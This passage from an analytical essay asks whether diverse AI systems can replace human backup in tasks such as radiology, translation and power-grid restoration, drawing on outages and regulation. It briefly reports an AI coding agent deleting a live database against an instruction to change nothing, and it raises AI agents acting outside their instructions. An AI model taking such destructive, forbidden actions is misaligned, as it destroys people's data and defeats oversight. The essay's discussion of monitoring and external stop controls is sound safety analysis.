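
The simplest way to keep a person's errors separate from A's is to hide A's reading until the person has recorded their own. Ghanem cites an earlier experiment in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, but notes that nobody has yet measured how the order affects the overlap between a reviewer's errors and an AI system's. The breast-screening readers provide indirect evidence, since they found far more of the missed cancers when they saw no prompts.

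Berger and colleagues tested a full procedure based on this idea. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This was more accurate than showing people the AI system's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The least accurate people gained the most, 8 points, while the most accurate gained 2. Berger and colleagues calculated these results from recorded decisions, so the results don't show whether radiologists would stay as careful if they knew a machine was reading the same scans.

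The procedure gains accuracy mainly by accepting more of the AI system's correct answers. When the AI system was wrong, the final decision was right 17 percentage points less often than a person working alone, because the tie-breaker often sided with the AI system against a colleague who was right. That is a serious defect in a backup meant to catch the AI system's errors. A hospital could reduce it by having the second radiologist investigate why the first disagreed with the AI system, though this would take longer than voting.

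If everyone's errors are independent, and each person is right with probability p and the AI system with probability a, the procedure is right with probability

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI system are both right, where the first person is right, the AI system is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and where the first person is wrong but the AI system and the second person are right. The vote is more accurate than the AI system alone only if the system's accuracy, a, is below p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). For radiologists who are right on 95% of scans, this limit is 99.7%. Model A, at 99.4%, is below it, but a slightly better model that exceeded the limit would be more accurate without the radiologists' votes.

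For 100,000 scans, the procedure would cut A's 600 errors to about 310. One radiologist would read every scan, and a second would read the 5,500 on which the first disagreed with A. The arrangement described earlier, in which a radiologist reads only the 700 scans on which models A and B disagree, left 285 errors. So in this example, using a second AI system reduces human readings from 105,500 to 700 without increasing errors. But it also takes away nearly all the radiologists' practice, and it still needs them to read about 95% of the hardest scans correctly.

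Real workloads would probably be higher than in the example, because the tie-breaker had to judge 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for tie-breaking.

### Regular work without AI

Judging first gives people practice only on the cases they judge. If A reads most scans alone, the hospital could set some aside for radiologists to read unaided. The Polish study gives a reason to doubt the earlier estimate that doing a fifth of the work unaided preserves most skill, because those physicians were still doing hundreds of procedures without AI when their detection rate fell. Unaided work may therefore protect skill less if people rely on the machine the rest of the time.

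Having radiologists practise without AI could also harm patients. In the MASAI trial, standard reading found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than AI-supported reading. If a service that screens 100,000 women a year returned a fifth of them to standard reading, it would find about 28 fewer cancers at screening, unless it also ran system A on those scans after the radiologists had recorded their readings.

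### Planted errors

A radiologist who checks A's readings would see only six errors in every 1,000 scans, too few to stay alert or learn from. The hospital could mix in old scans with known outcomes and attach wrong AI readings to them. Ghanem recommends this partly because earlier research found that experts stopped checking machines that were reliably right, but started checking again when the machines' reliability varied. He would also compare how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong, since a reviewer who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes isn't really checking it.

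Planted errors would also show how good each radiologist is as a backup. If a radiologist catches about 70% of them, the hospital needs around 80 planted scans to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. With one planted scan in every 100, the radiologist would have to read 8,000 scans. The test is useful only if the planted errors resemble those that A makes. Radiologists who learn to recognise the planted scans may also become careful only with those.

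Feedback may matter as much as the test. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that telling people how cases turned out can help them judge both their own decisions and the machine's advice. With a planted scan, the hospital can give this feedback the same day, but it would need a reliable way to keep the false readings out of patients' records.

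## What happens when every AI system fails at once?

If every AI system fails at once, the number of radiologists a hospital employs matters as much as their skill. Radiologists who stay in practice can read scans without AI, but a hospital that has given most of its reading to AI will employ far fewer of them than it needs to do that work without it.

All the systems may be unavailable, all may give the same wrong answer, or someone may judge them all unsafe and switch them off. The table shows which of a backup's four jobs each scenario leaves undone and who could do them.

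| Job | All unavailable | All wrong in the same way | All switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Done | Undone: people who read scans unaided, and pathologists | Done |
| Doing the work | Undone: radiologists, for urgent scans | Seems done | Undone: radiologists, for urgent scans |
| Deciding which answer is right | No answers to judge | Undone, since the answers agree: radiologists | Undone: regulators and radiologists |
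| Restoring the service | Undone: engineers | Cannot start until someone notices | Undone: engineers, and radiologists who test the result |

### The first hours of an outage

A failure in British air traffic control shows that people may be able to take over only a little of a machine's work. On 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for controllers received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software confused Devil's Lake in North Dakota with Deauville in France because both have the code DVL. It calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and stopped so that controllers would not receive corrupt data. The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped too, all in about 20 seconds.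 The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software because its main purpose was to cover hardware faults.

In a busy hour the software typically processed 800 flight plans. Staff typing by hand could manage about 60, or 7.5%, and had to keep the data on aircraft already in the air up to date before they could handle new flights. The limit on flights fell from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 30 an hour at 13:00. The failure disrupted the journeys of over 700,000 people and probably cost £75–100 million, but the inquiry found no reported safety incidents that resulted directly from it.

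NATS, the company that runs the system, estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to process 80% of the normal volume by hand. They would cost £10.75 million a year, about as much as one failure of this size every seven to nine years. The inquiry still accepted the company's case against hiring them, partly because so much typing would introduce errors.

### 10,000 scans and staff for 800

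Suppose the hospital belongs to a regional network that takes 10,000 scans a day, 600 of them urgent, and the network has kept enough radiologists to read 800. Those 800 scans are 8% of the volume, close to the share in air traffic control. If the radiologists read scans in order of arrival, they would reach only about 48 of the urgent ones. If they used triage, sorting the scans by urgency, they would read all 600 urgent ones and have time for 200 others.

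A short outage is then tolerable. After six hours, about 2,300 scans would be waiting, none of them urgent. If the AI systems could handle 20% more than their usual load once they returned, they would clear the backlog in a little over a day. The overlapping outages of September 2026 ended within hours, so they were the kind of joint failure that a small human backup handles best.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals by checking which of their internet services responded. About 58% of the disrupted services recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than two days. The researchers did not confirm the disruptions with the hospitals, some of which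 may have found ways around them.

During the CrowdStrike outage, Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, cancelled non-emergency surgery and asked staff to order only urgent laboratory tests and scans (Healthcare Brew, *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). These measures reduced demand as well as prioritising urgent cases. Doctors elsewhere went back to pen and paper (Mathews, *Doctors revert to pen and paper after CrowdStrike’s outage hits hospitals*, 2024).

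ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, had 8,647 crashes among its roughly 14,500 devices, but its staff report minimal disruption (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025, *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*). Accidental diversity helped, because the group had recently given clinical staff mobile phones. Many of the phones kept working, so nurses could still give medication when the computer beside them was down. The update also arrived just after midnight, when many of the servers that deliver patients' records were idle and so escaped the crash.

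These hospitals lost their screens and records, but their doctors still knew how to treat patients. Under the proposal, a hospital could lose its AI systems and have nobody who could do the work on paper.

### When hours become weeks

A three-week outage would leave about 193,000 scans waiting. With the same 20% of spare capacity, the AI systems would need more than three months to clear them. The network could try to rent extra capacity, but every other hospital would want it at the same time.

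Triage also works less well as time passes, because patients who can wait a day may not be able to wait a week. Suppose 1% of the waiting scans become urgent each day. By the fourth day, 276 of the 27,600 scans in the backlog would have become urgent. The radiologists have only 200 readings to spare, so some urgent scans would go unread from then on.

Triage also misses patients who aren't suspected of being ill. If 5 in 1,000 of the routine scans show an unsuspected cancer, 47 such scans arrive each day, and the radiologists' 200 spare readings would find one of them. Ireland's health service faced this problem after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Rob Landers, vice president of the Irish Hospital Consultants Association, said patients with suspected cancer were still treated as urgent, but he worried that patients in the backlog with unsuspected cancer might wait 8 to 12 weeks for a diagnosis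 (AuntMinnieEurope's *Concern grows in Ireland over fallout from cyberattack*). He also said laboratories and radiology had managed only about 5% of normal activity for three to four weeks, but the same article quotes a denial that radiology fell so far.

The 800 readings a day would be hard to sustain if other systems failed too. AuntMinnie's *Ransomware affects emergency radiology workflows* describes emergency departments where staff carried forms back and forth and walked to the radiology department to look at images. The researchers recommend teaching staff to keep records on paper, a skill that hospitals have to preserve separately from reading scans.

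The network could ask retired radiologists to return, have other doctors read the simplest scans and pause its screening programmes. In a local failure it could also send scans to another region, but in a joint failure that region would have lost its AI systems too.

### Too many requests for help at once

Even when AI systems are still working, they can overwhelm the people who support them if they all ask for help at once. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before they cross. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. So many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots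 in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

Each request was probably easy for a person to answer. But a company that expects requests to arrive at random times can have too few people when one event causes many together. If staff can answer 60 requests an hour and 600 arrive at once, the last car waits ten hours.

The hospital network has the same weakness if its radiologists judge only the scans on which models A and B disagree. At the rate in the earlier example, that is about 70 scans a day. If a new type of scanner made the models disagree on a fifth of all scans, 2,000 a day would need a radiologist, but the network's radiologists could read only 800.

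Waymo responded by changing its software so that the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests for human help, but it also means less human checking during a power cut. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which might cut the power, damage the roads and disable the network that connects the cars to people, all at once.

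### Many outages in one week

In November 2026, a series of American outages raised the question of whether one cause could stop many unrelated systems. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service went down for nearly a day on Thursday 12 November (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights (Gulf News, *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*). By the following Tuesday, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Marriott hotel company and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also suffered failures.

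Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, denied that anyone had coordinated an attack and called the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026)). He linked them to a rush to install security patches after the discovery of a flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use (Price and Claman's *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (2026)).

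In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI had created the rush because it now finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that organisations have to repair them immediately, "often all at once". If he is right, the outages had a common cause even though each organisation broke its own system.

The evidence for this is thin. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. The best-documented case also fits the theory poorly. In December, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced through installing a new router without knowing the main fibre-optic line was faulty, which flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line (FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The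 router was part of a long-planned modernisation, not an urgent patch.

Hurried patching could still make AI services fail together. Even if the providers of A and B normally update at different times, a serious flaw in software that both use would push them to install a fix on the same day. Waiting to patch is also becoming more dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times, Google warns that attackers now use AI to work out which flaw an update fixes and build an attack on systems that have not yet installed it.

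### When every system gives the same wrong answer

Suppose an update to a common make of scanner slightly changes its images, and every model begins to miss one kind of small tumour. The models then miss 20 of the network's 47 unsuspected cancers each day. Nobody has a reason to look for a problem, since the reports arrive on time and look normal.

A hospital could not detect the error by comparing the models' results. A and B still disagree on about 70 scans a day, because both classify the 20 new misses as normal.

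Agreement between AI systems can also make people less likely to check their answers. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right, but a hospital that assumed models A and B make errors independently would underestimate how often they fail together by a factor of about 70. It might then decide that checking the scans on which they agree is a waste of money. The underestimate grows with each extra model, because multiplying the error rates of five systems makes their agreement look almost infallible. A radiologist who saw a tumour on a scan that all five had classified as normal might well doubt their own reading.

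The air traffic software avoided this kind of failure because it contained a simple rule that an aircraft cannot leave British airspace before entering it. Because of this rule, the software failed with an expensive but visible outage instead of producing a wrong answer. Few such rules exist for scans, so somebody has to compare the models' answers with evidence that did not come from the models.

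Radiologists could read 100 randomly chosen scans a day before seeing any AI result, and would come across one of the new misses about every five days. In that time they would also have about 27 ordinary disagreements with the models, mostly because of their own errors, if they disagreed as often as the radiologist in the earlier example. Someone would have to follow up every disagreement with further scans or biopsies to find the new miss. If the network knew which scanners had recently changed, it would do better to concentrate these readings on scans from those machines.

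Otherwise it would have to wait for patients to develop symptoms. Each hospital might see only a few missed tumours, so someone would have to combine records from many hospitals to see the pattern. Tully and colleagues knew of no American organisation that could track even hospital outages in near real time, and outages are much easier to see.

If the discovery took six months, the models would have missed cancers in about 3,600 patients. The network would have 1.8 million scans it could no longer trust, and its radiologists would need more than six years to reread them all. If only a fifth of the scans came from the affected make of scanner, rereading those would take about 15 months, provided the radiologists did nothing else.

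### When someone switches every system off

Finding such an error could lead a regulator to suspend all the models. The nearest documented case is the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, which shut down its own computer systems as a precaution. Most appointments were due to go ahead, but X-ray appointments were badly affected (AuntMinnieEurope's *Ransomware attack leaves Irish radiology reeling after IT shutdown*). The service switched off more than 85,000 computers, and two of the more digitally advanced hospitals in the south suffered most, according to an Irish health service magazine (*More digitally advanced hospitals hardest hit by cyber attack*). At a cancer centre in Cork, only the laboratories had contingency plans, because they had been through computer failures before (*Dealing with digital paralysis*). If a second AI system hid every small failure of the first,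 staff would get less experience of dealing with failures.

A shutdown leaves radiologists with the same backlog as an outage, but the regulator can choose whether to impose it. The flawed models in the example still find up to 27 of the 47 unsuspected cancers each day, while the radiologists' spare readings find one when the models are off. A regulator that understood the flaw might let hospitals act on any tumour the models reported but treat every "normal" result as an unread scan. To judge whether this was sensible, the regulator would need people who could recognise what the models were missing.

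That compromise would not work if an attacker had tampered with the models, or if AI agents were acting outside their instructions. Their positive results might then be false too, and leaving them connected might be the main danger. The network would have to keep them off until they were repaired.

How long the regulator could keep the models switched off depends on how much of the work people can do without them. The backlog of unread scans would grow by 9,200 a day, and hospitals, patients and politicians would press the regulator to declare the models safe, whether or not anyone had shown that they were. A country that can do only 8% of the work without AI can legally switch it off, but may not be able to keep it off for more than a few days.

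### Starting again

Engineers often identify a fault long before they can repair its effects. CrowdStrike corrected its update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not receive the correction, and someone had to visit each one. In one health system, 18,000 computers crashed, and a manual repair took five to eight minutes (Becker's Hospital Review's *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage*). Repairing all of them manually would have taken 1,500 to 2,400 hours of work. Managers put yellow sticky notes on the most important computers to prioritize their repair.

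In the air traffic failure, the faulty flight plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and stopped again. An engineer with the authority to do a full restart took an hour and a half to reach the site, and staff did not call the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer's engineers, who understood how the two connected systems worked together, found the solution in about half an hour. A scan that crashed models A and B could cause the same loop, and someone would have to know how to remove the scan.

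The order of repairs can matter too. Some of the stalled Waymo cars blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, pointed out that clearing the streets could therefore require moving particular cars first.

Engineers may need AI to repair an AI outage. A hospital cannot restart a model that runs on a provider's machines, as ITPro notes, so it depends on the provider's engineers. They may be used to having AI search their records for the fault, write the correction and test it. They can use a rival's model if only their own provider fails, but if every provider fails at once, they have to do this work themselves and may be as out of practice as the radiologists. No documented outage appears to have lasted longer for this reason, but engineers have only recently begun to rely on AI so heavily.

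People can restore power, replace a router or return to an earlier version of the software without AI, if they have kept a copy and written instructions. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault across thousands of machines is harder. To prepare, providers could keep one model on separate machines, with its own power and login system, so that engineers could start it first and use it to repair the rest. For a similar purpose, electricity companies keep some power stations that can start without the grid. The backup model would not help if it had the same fault, and people would still need to practise starting it without AI.

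A restored model may run but not yet be fit for use. Johnny Yu, the IDC analyst, told ITPro that organisations should check its answers, because the same input does not always produce the same output. If AI agents caused the damage, someone must also reverse their unwanted actions without undoing legitimate ones from the same period.

After every model gave the same wrong answer, the network could not use one model to check another. Old scans with known outcomes would help only if they included the kind of tumour that the models had missed, so radiologists would have to read new scans to test the models. If they used 100 of their 800 daily readings for this, they could still read every urgent scan for the first two days. From the third day, each test scan they read could take the place of an urgent one.

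## For which tasks could diverse AI systems replace human backup?

A joint failure hurts the hospital network because some scans cannot wait and because nobody can tell from a report whether the reading is right. Many other tasks have at most one of these problems, so the proposal might work for them even if it fails in radiology.

### A test for each task

Ghanem bases how freely an AI system may act on five properties of each action: how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone can undo the action, whether a person has time to review it, whether something independent can check it, and whether an adversary can influence it. He considers reversibility the most important. He describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and the data survived only because the platform had kept a snapshot.

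His list is for software security, and he warns that physical systems, where people often can't undo an action, need separate treatment. With some changes, it can also help to choose a backup:

1. Does the task have a safe stop?
2. How long can an interruption last before it does serious harm?
3. Can a fixed rule or a proof check the answer?
4. Can people notice and undo a wrong answer before it does serious harm?
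5. Might an adversary want the systems to fail?
6. Could people do the task in the time available?

The first two questions are about outages, and a task passes this part if it can stop for longer than a joint outage is likely to last. The next two are about wrong answers, and a task passes this part if a rule would catch most serious errors or people would correct them in time. Diverse AI systems can replace human backup for a task that passes both parts. An attacker makes both parts harder to pass because they can choose when an outage starts and which wrong answer the systems give.

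The last question, whether people can do the task, matters when the task fails either part. If they can, some of them should stay in practice. If they can't, someone has to decide whether to depend on AI for it at all.

Two tasks in the same control room can need different backups. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than 90 seconds after voltages began to climb, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage, but Spanish operators had to connect them by hand. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically. But it also recommended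 more training for the people who restart the grid after a collapse, because that work takes hours and people can do it.

### Three tasks compared

| | Routine translation | Scan reading | Restarting a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop | Yes | Only for routine scans | No, because harm grows until power returns |
| Tolerable interruption | Days | Minutes to days | Hours |
| Check by rule or proof | Numbers and names only | No | Partly, by calculation |
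| Wrong answer can be undone | Usually | Often not | Sometimes, after losing hours |
| Adversary | Rarely | Possible | Possible, and may have caused the blackout |
| People can do it | Yes | Yes, but not at full volume | Yes |

**Translation.** Suppose a company uses model A to translate suppliers' letters and internal reports. If A is down for a day, most letters can wait, and staff can send the urgent ones to model B. If B is down too, it is enough for a simple automatic fallback to hold the documents or forward the originals marked as untranslated.

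Wrong translations are a bigger problem. A program can check that every number in the original also appears in the translation, but "1.500 Euro" in a German letter means fifteen hundred euros, and an English reader would take it for one and a half. If both models copy the number unchanged, their translations agree and pass the check. Still, someone would probably notice the mistake when the invoice arrived, and the company could correct it. Routine translation passes the test because its errors are usually correctable, even if both models often make the same ones.

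The company doesn't need its own human backup for translation. Many people grow up with two languages or learn a second one for other reasons, so the company could still find someone to read a disputed letter. Combining AI and people makes sense only for documents that fail the test because readers act on them before anyone can correct any mistakes, such as a contract or a leaflet about drug doses. Someone who knows both languages and the subject should check those.

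Reading the hospital's scans fails both parts of the test. Model B would cover an outage at A's provider, but it would miss many of the tumours that A misses. A simple automatic fallback could hold routine scans and move urgent ones to the front, but it couldn't read them. A small human reserve could read the urgent scans, but it would waste skilled people if they had nothing to do on ordinary days.

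A mixture solves that problem. The network's radiologists can read 800 of its 10,000 daily scans. On an ordinary day, they could read the 600 urgent scans before seeing any AI result, settle about 70 disagreements between A and B, and check 100 randomly chosen routine scans for errors the models share, for a total of 770 readings. During a joint outage, they would drop the last two tasks and keep reading the urgent scans, as they do every day. Patients would lose nothing from this practice, because on ordinary days A would still read the urgent scans too.

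Under this arrangement, it would be difficult to keep radiologists skilled and to replace them when they leave. The 100 random scans would contain an unsuspected cancer only about once every two days, so the network would have to add old scans with known tumours to give its radiologists enough practice. If each radiologist reads 50 scans a day, 16 can read 800, and with 30-year careers the network would need one new radiologist about every two years. No hospital can run a good training programme for so few trainees, so several regions would have to share one.

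**Restarting a grid.** After a blackout, operators first start a few power plants that need no outside electricity, a step called a black start. They use these plants to supply small islands of the grid, then expand the islands and join them. If they connect too much demand at once, an island can collapse and they have to begin again.

Researchers have started to apply language models to parts of this work. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026), a language model chooses from a list of feasible actions on a local network, and a conventional power-flow calculation checks its plan. In *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026), a language model coordinates and explains the restoration of a grid's sensors, while validated tools do the calculations and people supervise. Both designs use established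 calculation methods rather than a second language model to do or check the technical work.

A second AI system may not help much, because if both systems learned from the same flawed simulation, they would share its mistakes. Grid collapses are too rare to supply many real examples, so developers train and test restoration systems largely on simulated ones. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review, notes that an accurate model of a grid is hard to build, though some learning methods do without an explicit one. In Spain, rooftop solar panels that operators could not see or control contributed to the collapse and complicated the restart. A simulation without those panels would mislead both systems, and their plans could still pass a power-flow calculation based on the same data.

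The blackout could also disable the AI systems. During the restart in 2025, voice communication failed at some power plants and local distribution companies. T&D World's *Grateful Not Dead* describes an American power plant, more than 50 years ago, whose only backup supply was a line from the grid. When the grid failed, the pumps that oiled the turbine stopped, and the turbine, with 60 tons of spinning metal, destroyed itself. A grid operator that rented its restoration planner from a distant data centre would similarly risk losing access to it during a blackout.

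A European Commission (2017) regulation requires national grid operators to have control tools and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without outside power. It also requires a separate backup control room that can take over within three hours. An AI restoration planner would need the same protection, so it would have to run on the operator's own machines.

People restarted the Spanish and Portuguese grids, fully restoring Portugal's after about 12 hours and Spain's transmission grid after about 15½. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that 99.95% of demand was back by seven the next morning. The many difficulties included failed attempts to restart from local power plants in six areas, where operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests, and joint training for grid companies and power plants, at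 least every three years.

Simple automatic devices can protect equipment during a restart, but they can't plan one. The best combination is probably trained operators, an AI planner, and an independent calculation to check the planner's plans. If the planner could halve the length of a blackout, it would be worth using as the main system, but the operators would still have to be able to do the work without it.

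### Three functions that AI systems don't supply

Even where AI systems can do and check all the work, Ghanem thinks people must decide what the system should do, be accountable for it, and be able to stop it from outside.

**Deciding what the system should do.** Suppose the hospital asks for software that finds tumours in chest scans. A patient's scan shows a collapsed lung and no tumour, and models A and B both correctly report no tumour. A third model wouldn't help, because it would also be built to find only tumours. Ghanem argues that only the people a system is for are entitled to decide what it should do, even if they sometimes decide badly.

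A hospital or a parliament could let an AI system write the requirements instead. But somebody would have to tell that system what to aim for, so people would still make the most basic decision. Ghanem's argument mostly holds despite this objection, but it supports keeping only some human skills. A manager can decide how many needless recalls are acceptable for each extra cancer found without being able to read a scan, but it takes someone who knows what chest scans can show to notice that the requirements leave out collapsed lungs.

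Ghanem accepts that the function of answering for the system depends on the law and that a country could arrange it differently. Under current rules, the responsible party can already be a company, which could buy insurance and pay damages without employing anyone who understands the task. Accountability alone is therefore a weak reason to preserve skill. Ghanem wants the responsible person to have real authority and the competence to use it, which is a sensible standard but more than liability requires.

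**Halting the system.** An attacker who compromises the AI systems may also compromise every check that depends on them, so Ghanem wants a way to stop the systems from outside. He concedes that a simple automatic watchdog could do this, but argues that someone must still choose to trust it, set its limits and act on its warnings.

In the earlier example, a watchdog might help the hospital network detect the error caused by the scanner update in one month instead of six. Suppose A and B normally report 500 abnormal scans a day, and the update makes both miss 20 cancers a day. The daily count varies by about 22 through chance, so the drop would not stand out in a single day. Over 30 days, the models would report about 600 fewer abnormal scans than the expected 15,000, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 120. But the mix of patients also changes over the year,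 and only someone who can read the scans could tell whether there were fewer tumours or the models had begun to miss them.

### Tasks that people cannot do

The proposal is strongest where people can't provide backup. No operator could have assessed the Spanish grid and connected the remaining reactors in the last seconds before the collapse. Ghanem gives the example of isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data, which may have to happen before there is time to consult anyone. AI systems may also find patterns that people can't see. If a model could predict from a normal mammogram whether a woman would develop cancer within five years, no radiologist could take over that task, so a second model would be the only backup that could do the same job.

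In such cases the hospital loses nothing by choosing model B. B is useful if it works during some of A's outages, or if it gets right some cases that A gets wrong and the hospital can tell that it has, even if B isn't independent of A. Requiring a person to approve each prediction would be pointless if that person had no basis for disagreeing.

People could still limit the damage if both models failed. They could compare the predictions with what happened to the patients, although that would take years. They could also go back to inviting every woman for screening at fixed intervals, which finds cancers later but doesn't depend on the prediction. For decisions too fast for human review, Ghanem wants people to define in advance which actions the machine may take, and to include only those that someone can reverse in time. The machine must not take any other action without approval, even when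 the action can't wait.

This case supports buying a second AI system for superhuman tasks, but it gives no reason to abandon skills that people already have. It can also be hard to tell which tasks are beyond people. A trained person can type a flight plan, but no affordable staff could type 800 an hour. An industry can make human backup impossible by growing until only machines can handle the volume, or by letting its last experts retire, but it can't then use that impossibility to justify those choices.

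### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight and technical redundancy. Both apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes for the rules on robustness. Ordinary document translation is unlikely to be classed as high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

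The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but redundancy is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when something goes wrong, so a provider could choose a safe stop over a second AI system. Article 15 also doesn't require redundant systems to differ from each other, so its wording could allow two copies of the same model.

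A second AI system can't legally replace human oversight. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which include the resilience requirement in Article 15. A hospital that installed model B would therefore still need people to watch for the errors that A and B share. Human oversight also can't replace resilience, because Article 15 applies however many people supervise the system.

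But the Act doesn't clearly require a human backup either. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles explicitly requires those people to be able to do the task unaided, or requires enough of them to keep the service running. A hospital might comply with a handful of supervisors who could switch off both models but could read only a few of the waiting scans. A strict regulator could argue that nobody can properly override a reading without being able to read the scan, and courts may have to settle the question.

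Article 14 comes closest to requiring human redundancy in its rule on remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

### What the alternatives cost

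Nobody appears to have published the price of adding a second AI system to any of these three tasks. The price depends partly on which failures the second system has to cover. If the translation company wants model B only for outages, it can pay for B when A is down, plus a little for regular tests of the connection. The hospital also wants B to catch errors, so it has to pay for B to read every scan. Holding documents or routine scans until A returns costs almost nothing, but it delays the work.

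The resources needed to keep humans in reserve vary widely. The extra staff that Britain's air traffic company decided against would have cost about £54,000 each a year. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, a rule for North American power grids, requires at least two hours' training every two years for staff who start black-start plants and for field staff with unusual restoration tasks. For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, two hours every two years is less than 0.1% of their working time. Control-room operators need restoration training every year, but the standard sets no minimum number of hours for it.

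Grid companies can maintain this reserve with so little practice because the people in it operate switches and power plants every day, and an emergency adds only a few unfamiliar tasks. If AI took over their ordinary work too, they would have to practise all of it. The hospital is already in that position. If its radiologists need to do a fifth of the work unaided, by one model's estimate, that would take up several hundred times the share of working time that the two-hour rule does.

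An invented example shows how the hospital network could decide whether its reserve is worth the money. If a reading costs €10, having people read 800 scans a day costs €2.9 million a year, compared with €36.5 million for all 10,000. If the radiologists would discover the scanner error after one month instead of six, the reserve would prevent about 3,000 missed cancers. If an error like this happens once in 20 years, that averages 150 a year, at about €19,000 per missed cancer prevented. If it happens once in a century, the cost rises to about €97,000 each.

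These figures leave out what the radiologists contribute on ordinary days and during outages, so they make the reserve look more expensive than it is. They also omit the cost of training new radiologists and following up false alarms. No hospital has yet measured the most important number, which is how often several AI systems start making the same serious error at once.
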